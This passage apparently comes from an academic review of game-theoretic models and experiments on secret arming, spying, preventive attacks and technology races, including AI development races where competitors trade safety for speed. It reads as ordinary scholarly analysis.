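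A rival that discovers a secret programme therefore cannot assume that its purpose is surprise or deterrence, or even that the other state's leaders know about it. Leaders who do not know about a programme cannot reveal it or bargain over it. Joseph and Poznansky expect more ideas to fail after secret research than after open research, so the programme may be less threatening than its secrecy suggests. But they also expect secret research to produce some radical successes from ideas that open organisations would never have tried.

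## Models of spying on hidden military investment

A state that suspects a secret weapons programme can spy on it. If hidden strength causes war, better intelligence should make war less likely, and in many models perfect intelligence prevents it. But real intelligence is imperfect, and a modest improvement can raise or lower the risk, depending on what the states can do. The spying state may be able only to change its bargaining offer, or it may also be able to attack. Its target may respond by arming, refusing inspectors or jamming the signals.

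### Better information and harder bargaining

In the first example of hidden strength, a strong A fights unless it gets 70 out of 100, and B offers only 50 if it thinks the chance of a strong A is below one half. A's strength is fixed for now. Suppose B has a spy whose report on A's strength is right 80% of the time:

| Chance that A is strong | Risk of war without the spy | Risk of war with the spy | B's average without the spy | B's average with the spy |
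|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 5% | 40 | 41 |
| 60% | 0% | 12% | 30 | 34 |

In the first row, B would have risked the low offer without a report, but a report that A is strong leads B to make the generous offer. In the second row, B would have made the generous offer, but a report that A is ordinary leads B to make the low one. That report is sometimes wrong, but B accepts the risk because the low offer saves it 20 whenever the report is right.

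In the second row, the risk of war is greatest when the spy is just accurate enough for B to heed. B ignores a spy who is right less than 60% of the time. Just above 60%, the risk jumps from zero to 24%, then falls towards zero as the spy's accuracy approaches 100%.

B may also have to choose between spies and weapons. *Arms, Intelligence, and War* (Arena and Wolford 2012) models a state that divides a budget between the two. In the example, suppose the price of the spy could instead buy visible weapons that raise B's chance of winning by three percentage points. The weapons are worth 3 to B in either row, because B can offer A that much less. The spy is worth 1 in the first row and 4 in the second. B therefore buys weapons in the first row, where a spy would have cut the risk of war from 25% to 5%, and hires the spy in the second, where peace would have held even if B had bought weapons.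 Other prices would lead to other choices, but B chooses the option that gets it the better bargain, which may not be the one that makes war less likely.

### Attacks on a state that has no bomb

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, study a state, B, that can destroy a rival's weapons. The rival, A, secretly decides whether to build a nuclear bomb. If A has not built one, it can prove this by opening its facilities to inspectors. If A refuses to open them, B's intelligence service produces a signal, "bomb" or "no bomb", and B decides whether to attack. The signal can be wrong in either direction, and both states know how accurate it is.

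Admitting inspectors harms some governments more than others. A would rather admit them than be attacked if the harm is small, but would rather be attacked if the harm is large, perhaps because inspections would reveal its weakness to opponents at home or to other enemies. B does not know which is the case.

In the paper's main example, rescaled so that the best outcome is worth 100, the results are:

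| Outcome | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps a bomb | 100 | 0 |
| B destroys A's bomb | 0 | 70 |
| A has no bomb and B leaves it alone | 15 | 100 |
| A has no bomb and B attacks anyway | 10 | 20 |

There is a 90% chance that A is high-cost, and the signal is right 80% of the time. If B attacked only after a "bomb" signal, A would escape attack 20% of the time after building a bomb and get an average payoff of 20, compared with 14 if it built nothing. A would therefore always build, so B would want to attack regardless of the signal.

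To make building less attractive, B must also attack some of the time after a "no bomb" signal. If B attacks after 37.5% of these signals, A's average payoff is 12.5 whether it builds or not. A high-cost A then builds 82% of the time. A low-cost A opens its facilities, which lowers its payoff by 1.5, to 13.5.

B may thus attack an A that refuses inspectors and has no bomb, even after receiving a correct "no bomb" signal. B cannot tell that the signal is correct. Given how often such states build bombs, it still puts the chance of a bomb at 53% after the signal, so attacking and holding back are equally good for it. A could show that it has no bomb by admitting inspectors, but a high-cost A prefers the attack. In the example, B attacks in 73% of all cases, mostly with good reason, and it attacks an unarmed A despite a correct signal in about 5% of all cases.

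More accurate intelligence changes the behaviour of both states:

| Accuracy of the signal | Chance that an A refusing inspection has built a bomb | Chance of attack after "bomb" | Chance of attack after "no bomb" | Overall risk of attack if A refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 100% | 73% | 87% |
| 80% | 82% | 100% | 38% | 81% |
| 85% | 87% | 100% | 7% | 77% |
| 90% | 11% | 95% | 0% | 18% |
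| 95% | 6% | 90% | 0% | 9% |

The break comes at an accuracy of

(1 − r) / (1 − r + w),

where w is A's result without a bomb if B leaves it alone and r its result if B attacks, both as fractions of the value of keeping a bomb. In the example this is about 86%. (The paper prints 0.818, but its own formula gives 0.857.)

Below the threshold, better intelligence makes A more likely to build, because B trusts a "no bomb" signal more and a builder that escapes detection is therefore more likely to keep its bomb. Above the threshold, A rarely builds and nearly half of all "bomb" signals are false alarms, so B sometimes holds back even after a "bomb" signal. The risk drops much as it does in Debs and Monteiro's model, but it reaches zero only when the signal is perfect.

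A also gains when B's intelligence is more accurate. A's average payoff rises from 10.8 at 60% accuracy to 14.5 at 90%, because B attacks less often. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that A might want to leak information to B. Good intelligence can also replace inspections. Once the signal is right more than about 84% of the time, a low-cost A refuses inspectors too, because it prefers the risk that B's intelligence is wrong to the cost of inspection.

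These results depend on how much A wants the bomb. If peace without a bomb were worth 60 to A instead of 15, the threshold would fall to 60%, and B would not attack after a "no bomb" signal, even from a mediocre intelligence service.

Jelnov and colleagues apply the model to Iraq in 2003, where Saddam Hussein had reasons to fear that full openness would encourage Iran and Israel. The case fits the model's refusal of inspections better than its attack after a correct signal, because American intelligence wrongly indicated that Iraq had banned weapons. Jelnov and colleagues accept that Saddam may have refused inspections because he did not believe the United States would invade.

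### Disrupting a rival's intelligence

*Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a state A that can disrupt state B's intelligence about whether A is building a bomb. A has a technology that sometimes makes B's signal no more informative than a coin toss. A uses it only when it builds a bomb, because otherwise it wants B's signal to be accurate. B knows how often the technology works but not whether A is using it. B also knows how accurate its own intelligence is, while A knows only the range of possible accuracy levels.

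In one example, A's payoff is 100 if it keeps a bomb, 30 if it has none and is left alone, 10 if it has none and B attacks, and 0 if B destroys its bomb. The accuracy of B's intelligence is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%. Without any disruption, B attacks exactly when its intelligence signals "bomb", and A's average payoff is 25 whether it builds or not.

If A had a jammer that worked half the time and B still trusted its signal, building would be worth 37.5 to A and not building only 25, so A would always build. To prevent this, B has to be more aggressive. It now attacks regardless of the signal when the signal's accuracy is below 69%. Among states that refuse inspection, the share that build rises from 67% to 77%, and the risk of attack rises from 58% to 72%. A's average payoff falls to 20.6.

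The jammer hurts A because it leads B to attack more often, even when A has no bomb and therefore no use for a jammer. These extra attacks lower A's average payoff from not building. Its average payoff from building must fall too, because B could predict A's choice if one option were better than the other.

A would do better to scrap the jammer if it could prove that it had done so. But like a state that would like to promise not to arm, it has trouble making the promise believable, because if B believed it and relaxed, A would want a hidden jammer. The technology has one peaceful effect. Refusing inspectors now brings A less, so A opens its facilities whenever this costs less than 9.4, compared with 5 before. Better disruption therefore leads more states to accept inspection but exposes the rest to more attacks, so its effect on the total number of attacks depends on how costly inspections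 usually are.

In this model, B decides whether to attack according to how good its own intelligence is. B never randomises, but its choice looks random to A, much as Harsanyi suggested. A's expectations about B's intelligence can matter as much as its actual quality. If A expects it to be good, A builds less often, and a B with poor intelligence then ignores alarms. If A expects it to be poor, A builds more often, and the same B attacks even after a "no bomb" signal. Biran and colleagues find that A can therefore gain by overestimating B's spies.

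Some kinds of arming are hard to hide. In *Private Strength and Public Signals*, Boudreau and Roy (2025) consider two countries that can recruit more soldiers before a war over territory. People's willingness to join depends partly on how strong the army is, so a country has to disclose its strength to attract them, and its rival may learn some of what it discloses. In this work in progress, they study how the size of the territory and the preferences of recruits affect what a country reveals.

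### Doubt about what a rival knows

When a state spies, how much it has learned also becomes a secret. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux has argued that doubt about what a rival knows can itself cause war.

To see how, suppose A makes the demand this time and has a 60% chance of being strong. War is worth 50 to A and 30 to B if A is ordinary, and 70 to A and 10 to B if A is strong. A strong A demands 80. If B knows nothing more, it accepts, because fighting would give it only 18 on average. An ordinary A can bluff by also demanding 80, or it can ask for 70, which B always accepts. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B's spies have discovered its real strength, bluffing is worth 74 on average, so A bluffs.

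If B's spies have succeeded, B refuses A's demand and the two states fight, although both know that A is ordinary. A would have asked for 70 if it had known what B knew. B could announce that it knows the truth, but an ignorant B would make the same announcement, and offering proof might expose the spies.

Gibilisco and colleagues study a related uncertainty, B's doubt about whether A knows its own strength. As the first section explained, A can secretly pay to learn this before B makes an offer. For example, war might cost each side 10 and be worth between 35 and 65 to A, with every value equally likely. If B is sure that A has not learned its strength, it offers 50, the average. If B is sure that A has, it offers 55 to reduce the risk that a strong A refuses.

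| Cost of learning | Chance that A learns | B's offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55 | 33% |
| 2.4 | 94% | 53 | 38% |
| 3.3 | 88% | 51 | 41% |
| 4 | 0% | 50 | 0% |

A has the strongest reason to learn when B offers 50, because information is most useful to A when it is undecided between peace and war. As learning becomes more expensive, A will pay for it only if it expects an offer closer to 50. B's offers therefore get worse, and the risk of war rises even though A learns less often. Once learning costs more than 3.75, A does not learn and accepts 50.

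When A's result from war is much more uncertain, B would have to offer a great deal to satisfy the strongest possible A, so it makes a low offer aimed at weaker ones instead. An A that has learned it is weak accepts, but one that has learned nothing refuses, because the offer is worth less than the result it expects from war on average. Learning therefore prevents some wars in this case, and since greater uncertainty can give A more reason to learn, it can also make peace more likely.

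This effect can be small. In one example, war is worth 50 to A on average, it costs A 10 and B 5 on average, and learning costs 5. The risk of war drops from 71% to 67% at the point where uncertainty becomes large enough for A always to learn. The effect also requires that learning be moderately costly and that the uncertainty be at least partly about A's own costs of war. Gibilisco and colleagues prove the result when the uncertainty is only about those costs. The uncertainty must then be so wide that A might gain more from the fighting itself than B would lose, which would leave no bargaining range. If the uncertainty is only about who would win, as it mostly is with secret arming, more uncertainty never makes war less likely in their model.

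### When spying makes war less likely

Spying is safest when A has already armed and B can only adjust its offer. Consider again the one-sided model in which A can secretly arm at a cost of 10 and B offers 50 or 70. The earlier version assumed that B either discovered the truth or learned nothing. If B's spy instead gives a report that is right with probability a, A arms with probability a, and

probability of war = (1 − a) / 2.

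A spy who is right 80% of the time cuts the risk of war from 25% to 10%, even though A arms 80% of the time instead of 50%. A arms more often because B must stay in doubt even after a report that A is unarmed. Otherwise B would offer 50 after every such report, and A would always arm.

In the example with fixed strength, the same spy could raise the risk of war from zero to 12%. That cannot happen here, because B was never certain to make the generous offer.

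With this kind of spying, the risk of war is 10% whether or not A knows about the spy. If A doesn't know, it arms half the time, as it would without a spy. B benefits from secrecy, since its average payoff is 36 if A is unaware of the spy but only 30 if A knows, which is no better than having no spy.

Secrecy about B's ability to detect programmes is much more harmful if B can discover and attack them before the weapons are ready. In Debs and Monteiro's two-period example, a detection probability of 75% deters A from investing if A knows about it, so there is no war. But if A believes the probability is only 50%, it invests 71% of the time. B finds three quarters of these programmes and attacks them, so the risk of war is 54%. This is a little lower than the 64% risk when B detects only half of programmes, and B no longer attacks when A has no programme, because finding nothing now reassures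 it enough. Most of the benefit of good detection therefore comes from A knowing about it in advance.

The effect of more accurate spying also depends on timing. Once A has armed, every improvement in the accuracy of B's spying reduces the risk of war. While B can still attack A's programme, however, most of the benefit comes only when the spying becomes accurate enough that A stops investing.

B cannot convince A that it has crossed the threshold just by saying so. Even if B's intelligence were poor, B would want A to think it was excellent, because A would then build less often. To be believed, B might have to reveal something it could only have learned from its best sources, and A could use this to hide its next programme better.

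## Models of technology races with hidden progress

Secret research can be dangerous even without a war. Two states racing to build a powerful technology may both neglect safety because each fears that the other will finish first. In these models, the technology itself can cause a disaster that hurts both sides equally, such as an escaped pathogen or an AI system that its builders cannot control. Neither side can attack the other, so "risk" in this section means the risk of such a disaster, not of war.

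### Giving up safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

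A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Abandoning all safety adds only 1 to a team's score in the race, so skill matters more than cutting safety when µ is high.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it also makes failure one point more likely in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The two effects cancel, and larger cuts do more harm than good, so both teams choose full safety and the risk is zero.

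If each team knows only its own capability, x, less capable teams take more risk. In equilibrium, a team that chooses safety s wins with probability x − s. Its average payoff is s(x − s), which is highest when s is half of x. A team with a capability of 0.6 chooses 30% safety, and one with 1.8 chooses 90%. The more capable team always wins, and the average risk is 33%.

If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead. If it chose 50% safety, the other team would rather choose slightly less than 20% and win than lose. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 30%, where its rival could win only by abandoning safety altogether. The leader's safety always equals its lead, up to a maximum of 100%, and the average risk is 42%.

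| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (µ) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, a harm that comes from true knowledge. When teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a reckless winner is likely whenever the teams have similar capabilities, which happens more often. Doubling µ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter when capabilities are private, but only to about half when they are public.

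The fourth row shows that secrecy is not always safer than openness. When capabilities are public, halving the enmity doubles the safety a leader can maintain with a given lead, but when they are private, it raises each team's safety by only a third.

Complete ignorance is the safest condition throughout, but it would be hard to preserve as teams learn what works. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how difficult AI was or which methods would work. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

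*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race or pause, and repeats the warning about knowing too much about a rival's progress. But the original result assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win.

### When the leader can still lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption and applied the model to two states. Each state's performance is again its capability minus its safety, but a better performance now only makes victory more likely:

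probability of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in performance)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. Luck matters a great deal when m is low, but a small lead almost guarantees victory when m is high.

The next table shows the results when capabilities are public and enmity is 1. In this case, two evenly matched states each choose a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.2 wins | Risk if capabilities are equal | Risk if one state's capability is 0.5 higher |
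|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 69% | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 88% | 80% | 58% |
| 20 | 98% | 90% | 59% |

Disclosure can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. In a decisive race, states compete less if they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they discover that they are close. In the simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the race is safer with public capabilities when m is below about 6 and with private capabilities above that. As a race becomes less decisive, states that know they are close quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, weak states continue to cut safety because they don't know how strong their rival is.

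Decisiveness can change during a project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. The model suggests that openness is safest early in a project and most dangerous near the end. But a state would find it hard to switch from openness to secrecy without revealing its progress, because others would notice that it had suddenly stopped publishing.

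Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed it was behind in long-range missiles and built them quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so proof of the real Soviet position might have prevented the rush. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race and led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. Both cases show that information affects how much states rush, but they are weaker evidence about disasters, since the main danger of the missile build-up was war, which the model leaves out.

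*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies races between states that know each other's capabilities. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it finds that a wider gap between competitors lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, because a very hostile laggard may gamble on an unsafe technology.

The loser's work can also be dangerous, for instance if both states run hazardous tests. Suppose both states' safety levels count equally, enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own or the other's capability. Each state then chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety mattered (unless it would have chosen the maximum). Its caution still lowers its chance of winning by the same amount, but now removes only half as much of the danger.

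In both of these information models, chance assigns each state its capability, and states cannot choose whether to reveal their capability or whether to spy on their rivals. The models therefore show how uncertainty affects a race, but not whether states would create that uncertainty themselves.

### Choosing to hide a breakthrough

Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model competing firms that choose whether to disclose a discovery that would speed up the rest of the work. Firms are more likely to hide it when the prize for winning is very large. In the model, concealment does harm by slowing innovation, because rivals cannot build on a discovery they do not know about. A technology that promised lasting military superiority would be a very large prize, so the result suggests that states would want to conceal breakthroughs in the same races that worry Emery-Xu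 and colleagues.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied how concealment affects restraint. They wrote about AI companies after several company leaders had called for slower development, but thought the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

In this model, two sides can each develop a technology at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. The risk of disaster begins when the more advanced side gets ahead of safety research. The two sides can avoid this risk by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. Each side keeps a new system hidden for a fixed time, called the lag. Once the system goes into use, it brings benefits and risks, and the rival can see it.

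If one side secretly develops at full speed, the other finds out after the lag and starts to race too. But the other side cannot exceed the maximum speed, so it never catches up. If the lag is two years and safety research advances at half the maximum speed, the secret racer gains a lead equal to one year's work at maximum speed and keeps it until a disaster occurs.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the danger. Suppose a year's work at full speed raises a side's benefits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and both sides discount the future at 15% a year. Suppose also that the yearly risk is constant once the technology is ahead of safety.

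| Risk of disaster per year when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which both sides can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 4% | None |
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% | Any length |

Below 5%, the sides race even if they can fully see each other's progress. At 10% or more, neither needs to watch the other, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it against a rival that always paces. Hidden progress matters between these levels, where each side holds back only because the other would soon notice if it raced. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag by reporting on systems before their release.

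A shorter lag makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Whatever the lag, the model also has an equilibrium in which both sides race because each expects the other to.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose their level of safety once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side instead learns what the other has been doing and can respond, so the prospect of discovery discourages cheating. States had no such chance to respond when secret arming was followed by a single round of bargaining.

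Faster news can still do harm. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two sides that can stop permanently, while each learns of the other's stop only after a random delay. A side may also face a rival that will never stop. Suppose a race would end in disaster after a year on average, and each side sees only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop at all. With the other values that Fudenberg and Koh use, the outcome depends on the average delay:

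- If it is more than about 28 months, there is an equilibrium in which both willing sides stop at once.
- If it is between about 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- If it is less than about 7 months, stopping becomes possible again.

In the middle range, news arrives fast enough that each side would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, but too slowly for either to gain by stopping first. More trust or less danger would change the numbers, but a small improvement in monitoring could still make an agreement harder to reach.

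Monitoring may also need to become faster as an agreement goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries, one ahead of the other, that agree to restrain their AI development. In every variant that gives the countries some time to respond to a secret advance, they have less time 24 months into the agreement than at the start.

### Why preventive-war models give a different answer

In Debs and Monteiro's model, full transparency prevents war, partly because the threat of attack deters arming. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that discovers its rival's strength can only change how much safety it gives up. If the rival is close, giving up a little more safety could decide the race, so transparency makes doing so more attractive.

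States in these models also cannot bargain. In the table for public capabilities, two evenly matched states with a decisiveness of 10 each get 0.1 on average, but each would get 0.5 if both chose full safety. They cannot reach that outcome because either would gain by secretly cutting its safety (a commitment problem). Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out bargaining because they doubt that states would divide such a large prize the way they might divide a disputed territory, although they suggest that payments or shared technology might persuade a weak state that is behind not to race.

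The greatest difference arises when both states can see a wide capability gap. This often makes a decisive race safer, because the laggard has little hope of winning, but it also means the laggard has little to lose by fighting. With a decisiveness of 10 and a gap of 0.5, the laggard's average payoff is less than 0.03. If it could destroy the leader's programme and still keep a tenth of the prize's value after the damage of a war, it would rather attack. The threat of attack might make the leader hold back, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, but if the leader went ahead anyway, the same visibility that made the race safer could lead to war.

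## Laboratory experiments and cross-national data

The models predict what states would do if each chose its best strategy. In a laboratory, researchers can control what each player knows and so test whether people behave this way. They can't control what governments know, so studies of real states have to rely on indirect measures of uncertainty.

### Attacks when arms are hidden

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, directly compared hidden with visible arming. They put 228 students at Monash University in Australia into pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, both players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery. Each could also spend 1 dollar on a weapon and 1.50 on an attack. The instructions called weapons "tokens" and attacks "deactivating" the other player. The last round allowed only attacks.

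If a player attacked with more weapons than the opponent had, the opponent lost all earlier lottery earnings and 90% of later ones, and could no longer attack. If the attacker had fewer weapons, the attacker suffered the same losses instead. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered them.

An attack costs money and gains nothing, so nobody who cares only about money would attack in the last round. Players then have no reason to buy a weapon in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Game theory therefore predicts no weapons and no attacks, whether or not the players can see each other's weapons.

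| Version of the game | Pairs with an attack | Average spending on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons visible | 13 of 29 (45%) | 7.22 |
| Weapons hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | 7.60 |
| Weapons visible, one player starts half a weapon ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | 2.43 |
| As in the third row, but the players can also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | 3.27 |

Hiding the weapons cut attacks by about three quarters but did not reduce spending on weapons. With visible weapons, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and an attack followed in 13 of these, usually at once. With hidden weapons, one player got ahead in 16 pairs, and nobody attacked in any of them. The three attacks in the hidden version came in other pairs and ruined both players each time. One of the attackers later said it had been a mistake.

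Secrecy made attacks rarer, but this does not necessarily contradict Meirowitz and Sartori, because the hidden version leaves out what causes war in their theory. The players had nothing to divide, so hidden weapons could not lead anyone to reject a settlement. An attacker who misjudged the other player's strength also lost almost everything. The result is closer to Baliga and Sjöström's model of ambiguity, in which doubt about a state's weapons protects it even if it has none.

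The spending is harder to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that armed peace will break down when arms are hidden, because each side can save money by secretly not arming. Yet the players kept buying weapons that almost nobody used. Of those who bought weapons in the first two versions, 82% said they wanted insurance against attack and fewer than 5% said they wanted to attack. Twelve rounds may be too few for people to learn that such insurance is unnecessary, but frightened governments might also keep hidden arms for longer than the models predict.

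In the version with trade, the players also bargained over 7 dollars in each round. Pairs that stayed at peace split the money equally 89% of the time. Each extra weapon was associated with a demand only about 3 cents higher, and the relationship was statistically weak. The weapons were visible in this version, so no version included both secret arming and bargaining, which the theory combines. The players also could not choose whether to hide or reveal their weapons, an option Abbink and colleagues suggest studying in future experiments.

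A narrow lead was more dangerous than a wide one. In the third version, 15 of the 21 attacks came when one player led by half a weapon, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs ended up with a lead of at least one and a half weapons. The weaker player in those pairs had little chance of catching up, so the stronger one had less to fear.

In an older experiment, reported in *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984), players could ask to inspect each other's arms before each move, refuse such a request, or launch a surprise attack. Pilisuk studied how players used inspections to communicate their intentions.

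### Attacks on a rival that is growing stronger

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the commitment problem behind preventive war with students at Nanjing Audit University in China. A rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. The rising player makes an offer each time, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight ends the game. The winner takes all 20 tokens, and each player pays 5 tokens.

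In the basic version, the declining player has an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30% in the second. Fighting in the first stage is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11. The rising player can offer at most 10 in that stage and cannot make a binding promise about the second, so the theory predicts that the declining player always fights. If the first-stage chance of winning is 70%, fighting is worth 9, and the theory predicts that the rising player offers 9 and the declining player accepts.

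| Version | Value of fighting at once | Prediction | Share who fought at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 11 | Always fight | 57% |
| Smaller shift in power | 9 | Never fight | 41% |
| Promises are binding | 11 | Never fight | 44% |
| Players can chat first | 11 | Always fight | 29% |
| Same partner in every round | 11 | Always fight | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 | 7 | Never fight | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 | 15 | Always fight | 72% |

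The theory correctly predicted that a smaller shift would lead to fewer fights, but the difference was 16 percentage points rather than the predicted 100. This is a reason to trust the models more about the direction of an effect than about its size.

Some of the gap came from a concern for fairness. When fighting cost 9, an offer of 7 should have been enough, but many declining players insisted on 10. They fought only 8% of the time when offered 10. The rising players learned to offer that amount, and fighting almost disappeared in later rounds. In another experiment, described in *The Costs of Conflict*, players first chose how heavily to arm, and cooperation was nearly a third higher when more arms made conflict more destructive.

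Binding promises helped less than they should have, partly because the rising players often promised too little. Their two offers totaled less than 11 in 42% of cases, and the declining player then fought 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the offers were larger.

Two minutes of conversation worked better, even though nothing the players said was binding. Many pairs agreed on an equal split, either 5 tokens in each stage or 10 in the first and none in the second. Announcing a plan for the second stage had no detectable effect by itself, so the conversation probably helped players agree on a fair division rather than trust each other's promises. Secret arming poses a different problem for diplomacy because states also have a reason to lie about their strength when they talk.

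The declining players knew exactly how the odds would change, so none of them could fight a mistaken preventive war. To test Debs and Monteiro's model, an experimenter would have to let the rising player secretly decide whether to become stronger and give the other player imperfect evidence of that choice.

In a survey of conflict experiments, Abbink notes that researchers can change one factor at a time in a laboratory, but that the artificial setting may make the results a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. The first two versions of the first experiment differed only in whether players could see each other's weapons, so this almost certainly caused the difference in attacks. This doesn't show that secrecy would restrain a government. The Monash students earned about 32 Australian dollars each on average and those in Nanjing about 10 US dollars, and Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that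 losing a few yuan is nothing like losing hundreds of millions of lives. They also told every player the exact rules and payoffs, which leaders in a real crisis would have to guess.

### Measuring uncertainty between states

Unlike laboratory experiments, studies of real states involve real stakes, but researchers cannot observe how unsure one government was about another's strength. In *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2021) derived measures of this uncertainty from published estimates of countries' military capabilities.

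A related working paper by the same two political scientists explains one such measure. Government agencies and non-profit organisations often revise their estimates when better information arrives. If an agency first reports that a country has 100,000 troops, and several years later changes its figure for that year to 130,000, the size of the revision suggests how uncertain the first estimate was.

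Kaplow and Gartzke argue that uncertainty about a country depends on its characteristics and its wider strategic environment. Their study helps identify countries whose strength is hard to judge, but because neither factor is a decision to hide weapons, it does not show how much of the difficulty is intentional.

The measure also misses secret programmes that are never discovered, because the estimates never change and the state looks easy to assess. A revision may also reflect a new way of counting troops, and governments may have had secret intelligence that the published estimates left out. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and errors in military spending figures threaten the validity of existing findings. They combined many sources in a statistical model to estimate the missing values.

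Irajpanah (2023), in *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, analysed the language of 188 National Intelligence Estimates, formal assessments by American intelligence agencies. The analysts seemed at least as uncertain about evenly matched rivals as about rivals of very different strength, and found the evenly matched ones more threatening. Bargaining theories imply that rivals of very different strength create more uncertainty. A government's sense of uncertainty may therefore differ from what theorists would expect.

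Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders' certainty about an opponent's forces promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when it does not. He expects unjustified certainty to be most common when leaders have no combat experience, or when the people who run a country's diplomacy have no part in the assessment. The models of hidden arming leave out unjustified certainty because they assume that states always draw the right conclusions from what they know.

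### Uncertainty that makes states cautious

In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (2016), Bas and Schub developed a measure of uncertainty that covers groups of states as well as pairs, and found that greater uncertainty about a war's outcome makes war less likely. Researchers had long thought that two states of similar strength were more likely to fight because neither could be sure who would win, as Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) explains.

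Suppose states A and B have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100, and war costs each of them 10. War is then worth an average of 40 to each state, so the bargaining range runs from 40 to 60. If both states dislike risk enough to give up another 10 to avoid the gamble, the range widens to 30 to 70.

Bas and Schub are concerned with chance in the fighting itself. Both states in the example know the odds, and neither has private information. Secret arming does give one state private information about its strength, so the example does not refute Meirowitz and Sartori. In another 2016 study, Bas and Schub linked secret alliances to a higher risk of conflict between states. That result is closer to the theory of secret arming, because a secret ally is a hidden source of strength.

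In the one-sided model, B offers A either 50 or 70. If B disliked risk, it would offer 70 on weaker suspicion that A had armed. A would then have to arm less often to keep B unsure which offer to make, and war would be rarer than the 25% in the original example. The model may therefore overstate the danger of war if leaders are cautious, but caution alone would not remove it.

### Predicting single wars and predicting how often they happen

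In statistics, the error term is the part of an outcome that the measured variables do not explain. Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that if rational states fight because of uncertainty, the start of a war belongs in that term. States adjust their offers to everything they can both observe, so if an outsider could see that an offer would lead to war, the states usually could too, and would settle. So whatever makes one crisis end in war and another in peace must be something that at least one of the states did not know.

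In the one-sided model, for example, even a better theory would not let B predict which of its low offers will lead to war, because B would change its offer if a sign reliably revealed A's arms.

The best reply is that the theory can still predict how often war happens under different conditions, much as an insurer can predict the number of accidents without knowing who will have them. In the same model, the risk of war rises from 25% to 40% when the cost of arming rises from 10 to 16, and a researcher could compare the two rates.

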